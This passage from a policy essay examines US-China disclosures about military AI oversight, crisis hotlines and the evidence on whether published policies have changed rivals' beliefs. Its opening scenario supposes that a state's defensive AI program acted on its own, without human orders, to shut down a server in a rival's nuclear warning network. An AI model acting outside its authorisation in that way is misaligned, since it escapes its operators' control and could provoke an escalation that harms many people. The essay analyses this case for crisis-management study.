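The timings below are invented.

| Minute | What happens | What B can conclude | What A can conclude |
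|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B's centre loses data from one satellite | Something has failed, or an attack has begun | Nothing, because A's operators have not noticed |
| 3 | B's engineers trace the shutdown to A's network | Somebody in A broke the rule, or the program acted alone, as it did in A's tests | Still nothing |
| 5 | B's duty officer rings and gives the code phrase | The call has reached the right desk | The call is genuine, and the server matters to B. A's log shows no human order |
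| 7 | A reports an "unauthorised disruption" and tells the program to stop | If A is telling the truth, the interference should end by minute 12 | Its own program probably caused the problem |
| 11 | The server restarts | This fits A's account, but also an attack that has already done its work | The program obeyed |
| 15 | All the data return, and B's other warning sensors have worked throughout | An attempt to blind B would probably have hit those too | B had a harmless explanation to consider |

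Shoker and colleagues argue that a state may be more readily believed when it blames an incident on a weakness it has already disclosed. Suppose state A has told state B about a fault it found in testing, and an incident resembling that fault later occurs. Before considering the disclosure, B puts the chance of an accident at 30%. An accident would resemble the disclosed fault 80% of the time, and a deliberate attack 20% of the time. A quick recovery would follow 90% of accidents and 40% of attacks. If B sees both the resemblance and a quick recovery, it should raise its estimate to about 79%. If A had never disclosed the fault, B would have only the quick recovery to go on, and its estimate would be about 49%.

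The disclosure could also give A an alibi, because A could make an attack look like the fault it had described. If a deliberate attack would resemble the fault 60% of the time instead of 20%, B's belief at minute 11 would fall to about 0.56. A third country that learned of the fault could lure A's program onto B's servers to start a fight.

The call at minute 5 also puts B at a disadvantage, because by complaining about this server B reveals to A that it is used for nuclear warning. Jiang suggests that the two countries explore how to recognise such shared civilian and military systems and avoid attacking them. But a list of machines A must never touch would also show A what to target. B might prefer to name a broad category, such as commercial satellites, even though A would then have to avoid many systems that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

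The call might go unanswered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days or longer. Both governments could reduce this problem by authorising their duty officers in advance to say that an event is under investigation. Jiang's hotline would allow that answer, which commits neither side to an explanation.

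A's attempts to calm B could also alarm it. If A took all its other defensive programs offline at minute 7 to check them, B might wonder what A was preparing for. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A and B would need to agree beforehand on what such steps meant.

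### American objections

Disclosing how the United States tests its weapons could help China build better ones. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that much military AI comes from companies whose testing practices are already partly public. Governments can therefore refer to those practices in an agreement without opening a classified programme. This works for general methods but not for a warship's fire-control software, which has no public equivalent.

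Perry World House also thinks people exaggerate the objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement could stay relevant for longer than the latest model does. This argument seems right for doctrine and training, but less so for a particular vessel's software.

Another fear is that talks will lead to limits that only the honest side obeys. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, advises the United States to talk but sign no agreements. It cites Japan, which left the naval treaty system in 1934 and built warships freely after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

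R Street's argument applies to Sisson's rule on cyberattacks and Kahl's pledge about routine encounters, because the United States could keep both promises while China secretly broke them. It hardly applies to a duty desk or a notice of exercises, neither of which limits weapons. R Street itself supports crisis channels and voluntary norms.

Some Americans also suspect China of using safety talks to win other concessions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, the United States brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Carnegie rejects any deal that trades advanced chips for Chinese promises on safety. But drawn-out talks help China only if Washington holds off on measures against it during them, and Washington tightened its chip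 controls just before the Shenzhen meeting.

CNAS answers the charge that diplomacy encourages accommodation by arguing that talks also let Washington warn Beijing how it would respond to particular actions. It accepts that China's poor record on a 2015 cyber agreement is a reason for vigilance. Because the United States already has a policy on military AI, its diplomats can explain it without making new concessions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* adds that staying away from talks would not reduce the risk and would only remove American voices from the discussion. China could still listen and offer nothing in return, which Washington could guard against with the small, matched steps that Jervis recommended.

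### Chinese objections

Xiao Qian, a Chinese participant in the dialogue, writes in reply to Sisson that China sees American export controls and investment screening as attempts to contain its AI development and preserve American hegemony. Xiao argues that the resulting mistrust has left very little room for cooperation. From this point of view, an American request for openness comes from a country trying to keep China behind.

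Jiang writes that Beijing blames the danger more on the "unilateralism of specific countries" than on the technologies themselves. He worries about plans to launch 40,000 satellites for Starlink, the American network, when China has fewer than 1,000 in orbit. He describes Chinese concern about American plans to use cyberattacks and jamming to disable an enemy's missiles before launch. If China takes those plans seriously, it has a good reason not to describe how it supervises its nuclear networks, because the description could help an attacker, and that danger is greater for the side that thinks it is weaker.

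Chinese officials also doubt that the stronger side will show restraint. After reports that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that China opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance" (TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*). A hotline would not have prevented either campaign. Chinese officials already say that the encounter rules encourage more American patrols near China, and a hotline might do the same.

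Jiang proposes that the two countries combine openness with a promise not to attack the AI systems in each other's nuclear command networks, including by corrupting their data. Neither country could verify in advance that the other would keep this promise, and Jiang accepts that his proposals fall far short of credible and verifiable assurances. He still thinks doing nothing would make the security dilemma worse.

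Xiao proposes that each side name a few sensitive areas that it will not discuss, avoid adding to them, and exchange practices on less sensitive subjects. Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that runs the Chinese side of the dialogue, suggests starting with misuse by groups outside government, including AI-enabled cyberattacks. This is an easy place to begin because neither government would have to describe its own forces, but it would not help the captain of B's frigate.

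According to Jiang, some Chinese experts see a promise never to use nuclear weapons first as a better safeguard, because it simplifies nuclear command and gives leaders more time. China has made that promise since 1964. If B had such a policy and meant it, B's leaders could wait well beyond fifteen minutes for their data to come back. But the United States has repeatedly declined to adopt the policy, and American planners have long doubted that China would keep to it in a war.

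## Have disclosures changed what rivals believe or do?

Proposals for the United States and China to disclose more assume that disclosure has some effect. Since 2012, governments have published enough about military AI for outsiders to start looking for evidence of that effect.

| Test | Evidence that would pass it | Evidence that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Did conduct match? | Outsiders can see the disclosed rule at work, for example in yearly counts of approvals and refusals | A weapon enters service without a review the rules require |
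| Did the rival's beliefs change? | Its analysts cite the disclosure when they revise an estimate | They know the disclosure and repeat the old estimate |
| Did the rival's behaviour change? | It copies a procedure, explains a restraint by the disclosure, or holds fire because of it | It cites the discloser's supposed carelessness as a reason to loosen its own rules |

### American promises and American practice

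The Pentagon's directive makes the most specific promise, that senior officials will approve a non-exempt autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes a reporter's months of asking how the department was carrying out the reviews. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still called the department "largely unforthcoming" about them. A foreign navy that saw an American drone pick its own target could not tell whether it was seeing a breach, an exemption or an unannounced waiver.

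The best evidence of a gap between promise and practice comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It examined the Pentagon's progress on a plan, published in 2022, with 64 tasks for putting its ethical principles on AI into effect. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the tasks, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). It had completed about 55%, short of its own 76% target for the previous fiscal year.

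Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that four parts of the department told GAO's auditors they had run into problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations.

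GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases the respondents said that no requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor what the system produced, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Pentagon had 378 AI projects, so ten selected ones can't show how common these problems are. The audit showed that the department was behind on its own plan, but did not show that anyone had used a weapon against the rules.

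A rule can also remain in place while the means of enforcing it shrink. The Pentagon's independent testing office oversaw only 15 of about 110 fast-track weapons programmes in February 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Pentagon has since asked Congress for a budget that would cut the office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Most of the fast-track programmes may have little to do with AI, but the directive relies on testing to show that autonomous weapons work as intended.

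The speed of recent fighting also raises doubts about how much thought officers can give each target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in remarks published by AFCEA, a defence technology association, that the army teaches a headquarters cell to handle 13 or 14 targets a day. In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, he said American forces handled "more than 1,000 a day" and 13,000 in 38 days. That total averages about 340 a day, so the higher figure may describe the busiest days. Even 340 is the normal workload of about 25 such cells. Without knowing how many officers took part, nobody can work out how long each had to consider a target, and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets no minimum.

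### Policies that changed in the open

The American government announced most of its policy changes since 2025, so those changes were not breaches. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use". According to GAO, the strategy issued that month said that responsible AI should use models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military applications. In February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

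President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, replacing President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance attached to it. That guidance had barred agencies from removing people from the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contained much the same commitment, and withdrawing the guidance doesn't prove that anyone changed how the nuclear forces work. But a Chinese planner who had treated the 2024 text as a lasting commitment would have been wrong within two years.

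When a state changes its policy openly, its rival at least knows the current policy, which it would not after a secret change. But even an open change makes the next disclosure less useful. Suppose B believes with a probability of 0.83 that A's officers approve each shot, and thinks there is a 30% chance each year that A will drop the rule without B finding out. After a year without news, B's belief should fall to 0.58.

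The Pentagon's 90-day deadline to update the directive passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition by early December, so foreign readers have only the text that the president has ordered officials to rewrite. He also ordered a yearly review, which *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. A rival would then know when to check for changes. A classified annex to the memorandum was due within the same 90 days, and foreign readers can only guess what it covers.

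### China and Russia

China's promises are so narrow that it could hardly break them with the weapons it is known to have. The ban it called for in 2018 covered only the use of fully autonomous weapons. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, complained that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Even if the advertisements were true, China's proposed ban would have allowed the sales.

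At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed large uncrewed submarines, drones built to fly alongside crewed fighters, and armed four-legged robots. Foreign analysts could work out the size of the submarines and drones from the parade, but not who must approve a shot.

Russia's position, that the person planning an operation decides whether to use an autonomous weapon, is even harder to contradict. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, though it had wreckage to examine. Even if the description is right, a Russian soldier had decided to launch the drone, which is all Russia's paper requires.

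| Disclosure | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American senior review of autonomous weapons | The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the process | Unknown |
| American plan for responsible AI | 29 of 64 tasks unfinished in April 2026 | Documented shortfall |
| American guidance of 2024 on AI in national security | Trump rescinded it in June 2026 | Open change |
| China's call to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons | Companies advertised such drones, and the army paraded uncrewed ones | No breach shown, because the promise is narrow |
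| Russia's statement that the planner decides | Ukraine reports a drone that selects its own targets | No breach shown, because the promise is loose |

The most specific disclosures look worst in this table because they give critics more to check. A government that wanted to avoid embarrassment would therefore write vague disclosures, as Russia does.

### What each side's analysts believe

The Pentagon's directive has been public since 2012, but many people who cite it misunderstand what it requires. Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often refer to a nonexistent American rule that a human must be "in the loop". So the directive probably has changed beliefs, but partly by making American policy look stricter than it is. This kind of reassurance could easily backfire. If an American vessel chose its own target, a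 rival that believed the rule existed would accuse Washington of breaking its word, even though the crew ashore might have followed the directive exactly.

Chinese officials seem to pay close attention to American documents. Gregory Allen, an American researcher who met some of them for a 2019 CNAS report, found that they understood American thinking on autonomous warfare well. American officials knew less about Chinese thinking, partly because many Chinese documents had not been translated. If that is still true, hiring a few translators might teach American officials more about Chinese policy than another round of statements would.

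Two CSET studies of Chinese views on military AI do not show whether the directive reassured Chinese experts or otherwise changed their beliefs. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles that Chinese officers, engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Many of the writers worried that China's armed forces were behind the American ones in fielding AI, and they saw the technology as a chance to catch up. An earlier CSET study found that many Chinese experts feared AI in either country could lead to unintended escalation. Those findings concern American strength and the technology's dangers, not American oversight. A Chinese officer could think that the United States is ahead and also that it supervises its weapons badly.

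In 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman criticised what American forces had reportedly done with AI in Venezuela and Iran. One spokesman's remarks are weak evidence, but they suggest that Beijing judges American restraint more by military operations than by published documents.

American analysts have mostly relied on sources outside Geneva for information about China. To study the modernisation of China's armed forces, RAND (2026) analysed more than 100 articles from 16 journals linked to those forces, along with officers' public statements and press reports. Brookings' *AI weapons in China's military innovation* (2020) concluded from public information that the country's path on autonomous weapons "remains uncertain". By then, China had been submitting papers on these weapons in Geneva for about four years.

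In the clearest official statement of American belief, the June memorandum accuses America's competitors of employing AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It doesn't name China, but China is the obvious competitor, and Biden and Xi had agreed on their sentence about human control of nuclear weapons only 19 months earlier. The passage is also an argument for cutting "undue bureaucracy" at home, so it may exaggerate what American intelligence officers privately think. The memorandum also tells the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI, including any governance and policies that threaten American security. This suggests that the White House considers China's rules worth knowing and would rather not depend on Beijing to describe them.

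Some Americans describe the benefits of talking in a way that might also discourage China, because it implies that a Chinese disclosure would succeed by making China easier to attack. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said in July 2026 that dialogue on AI gives the United States a view of China's successes and failures. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

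Experiments could measure belief more directly. The experiments by Quek and Takei dealt with threats and promises in general, not with statements about who approves a weapon's shots. A researcher could give officials the story of A's vessel and B's frigate, tell only half of them about A's declaration, and ask them all how likely it is that an officer approves each shot.

If answers typically vary by about 25 percentage points around the average, the study would need roughly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in belief from 0.50 to 0.54, the effect of the easily made declaration in the earlier example. It would need only about ten in each group to detect the effect of the more burdensome disclosure, which raised belief to 0.83. Few researchers could recruit 1,200 Chinese or American officials, and a smaller study that found no effect would rule out a large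 effect but not a small one.

### What rivals have done differently

The best candidate for a change in behaviour is China's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American official had publicly asked for such a statement six months earlier. But China did not adopt a procedure along with the statement, and it may have followed the same policy for decades, in which case only its willingness to say so had changed.

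The June memorandum is evidence for the opposite view. It cites the carelessness of America's competitors, complains about American bureaucracy, and then orders faster adoption. This resembles the race to cut human checks. The administration also had other reasons for wanting speed, so even a Chinese disclosure it fully believed would have removed only one of several arguments for faster adoption.

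The talks of autumn 2026 have not visibly slowed the American build-up either. On 30 September, five days after Xi left Washington, Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027, under a schedule issued on 30 November, 11 days after the Shenzhen meeting. If Congress did not pass a law in time, officials would create the command with delegated powers. These plans don't contradict the understanding that Bessent described, since the United States could buy many thousands of drones and still have officers approve their shots.

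The directive's clearest effect on behaviour may be domestic. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the directive's review process into law and require both records of how a system selected its targets and a repository of failures and near misses. According to Liang, recent bills of this kind reflect unease about the Trump administration's policy changes, not anything China had disclosed, and it was unclear whether Congress would pass this one. Still, the senators could write the review into a bill partly because the Pentagon had published it.

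No disclosure is known to have defused an incident. American officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship early in 2026 by rechecking their own intelligence, not because of a disclosure.

### Why the effects look weak

Several explanations are plausible, and they imply different remedies. One is that governments wrote these documents for readers other than their rivals. The directive instructs the Pentagon's own staff, and much of the most useful information goes to Congress. Legislative text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would require the defence secretary to notify Congress of every waiver of the directive within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. These details would be very helpful to a rival, but it has no right to receive them.

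Lack of detail in disclosures explains the American view of China better than it explains the Chinese view of the United States. The US directive is detailed, but its readers can't check how the Pentagon applies it.

The GAO audit suggests that outside checking can make a disclosure believable even when it isn't reassuring. The GAO works for Congress and gains nothing by flattering the Pentagon, so a Chinese analyst has good reason to trust its finding that seven of ten posts were empty. The audit probably made the United States look more open, even though it made American oversight look worse.

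The two governments announced the incident channel only in September 2026, so it has had little time to change what rivals believe or do. Lack of time is a poor explanation in the case of the directive, which people were still misquoting after 13 years.

### Crises that did not happen

Defenders of disclosure reply that its successes are invisible. If B's captain calls the duty desk and holds fire, there is no battle for newspapers to report. This argument is sound but limited, and some arithmetic shows its limits.

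Suppose that encounters between A's vessels and B's frigates lead to shooting once every ten years on average, and that disclosure halves the rate if it works. The probability of five years without shooting would then be about 61% if disclosure does nothing and 78% if it works. After five such years, someone who began undecided should raise their belief that disclosure works from 50% to only 56%, and they would need about 28 years without shooting to reach 80%. Peace so far is therefore almost no evidence for disclosure, and since a success would take decades to detect, the lack of a proven one is almost no evidence against it.

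Navies could learn much faster from near misses because they happen often. If there are normally ten close passes a year and disclosure would halve them, a single year with only five should raise the same person's belief that disclosure works to about 0.82, provided that nothing else had changed. The frequency of near misses is also why the Cold War evidence is strongest at sea. The Senate's proposed repository would collect reports of near misses on the American side, though an increase might only mean that crews had started reporting them.

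Averted crises leave some traces in duty logs, diplomatic cables and eventually memoirs. Historians know what Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline in 1967 because the messages survived. Defenders can reasonably ask critics to wait for such records, but can't count unseen successes as evidence in the meantime.

They also reply that rivals need shared terms and contacts before disclosure can reassure them. The confusion over the directive supports this view, and Just Security argues that people still can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Some also see value in setting an example. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, the Pentagon's published policy sets a high international standard, although this affects a rival only if it adopts the standard.

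This reply is easier to test than the one about invisible successes, because outsiders could check it within a few years. If it is right, the two governments would publish matching definitions, answer routine test calls, and send the same officers to successive meetings. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing could not agree on a single name for the technology their new channel covers.
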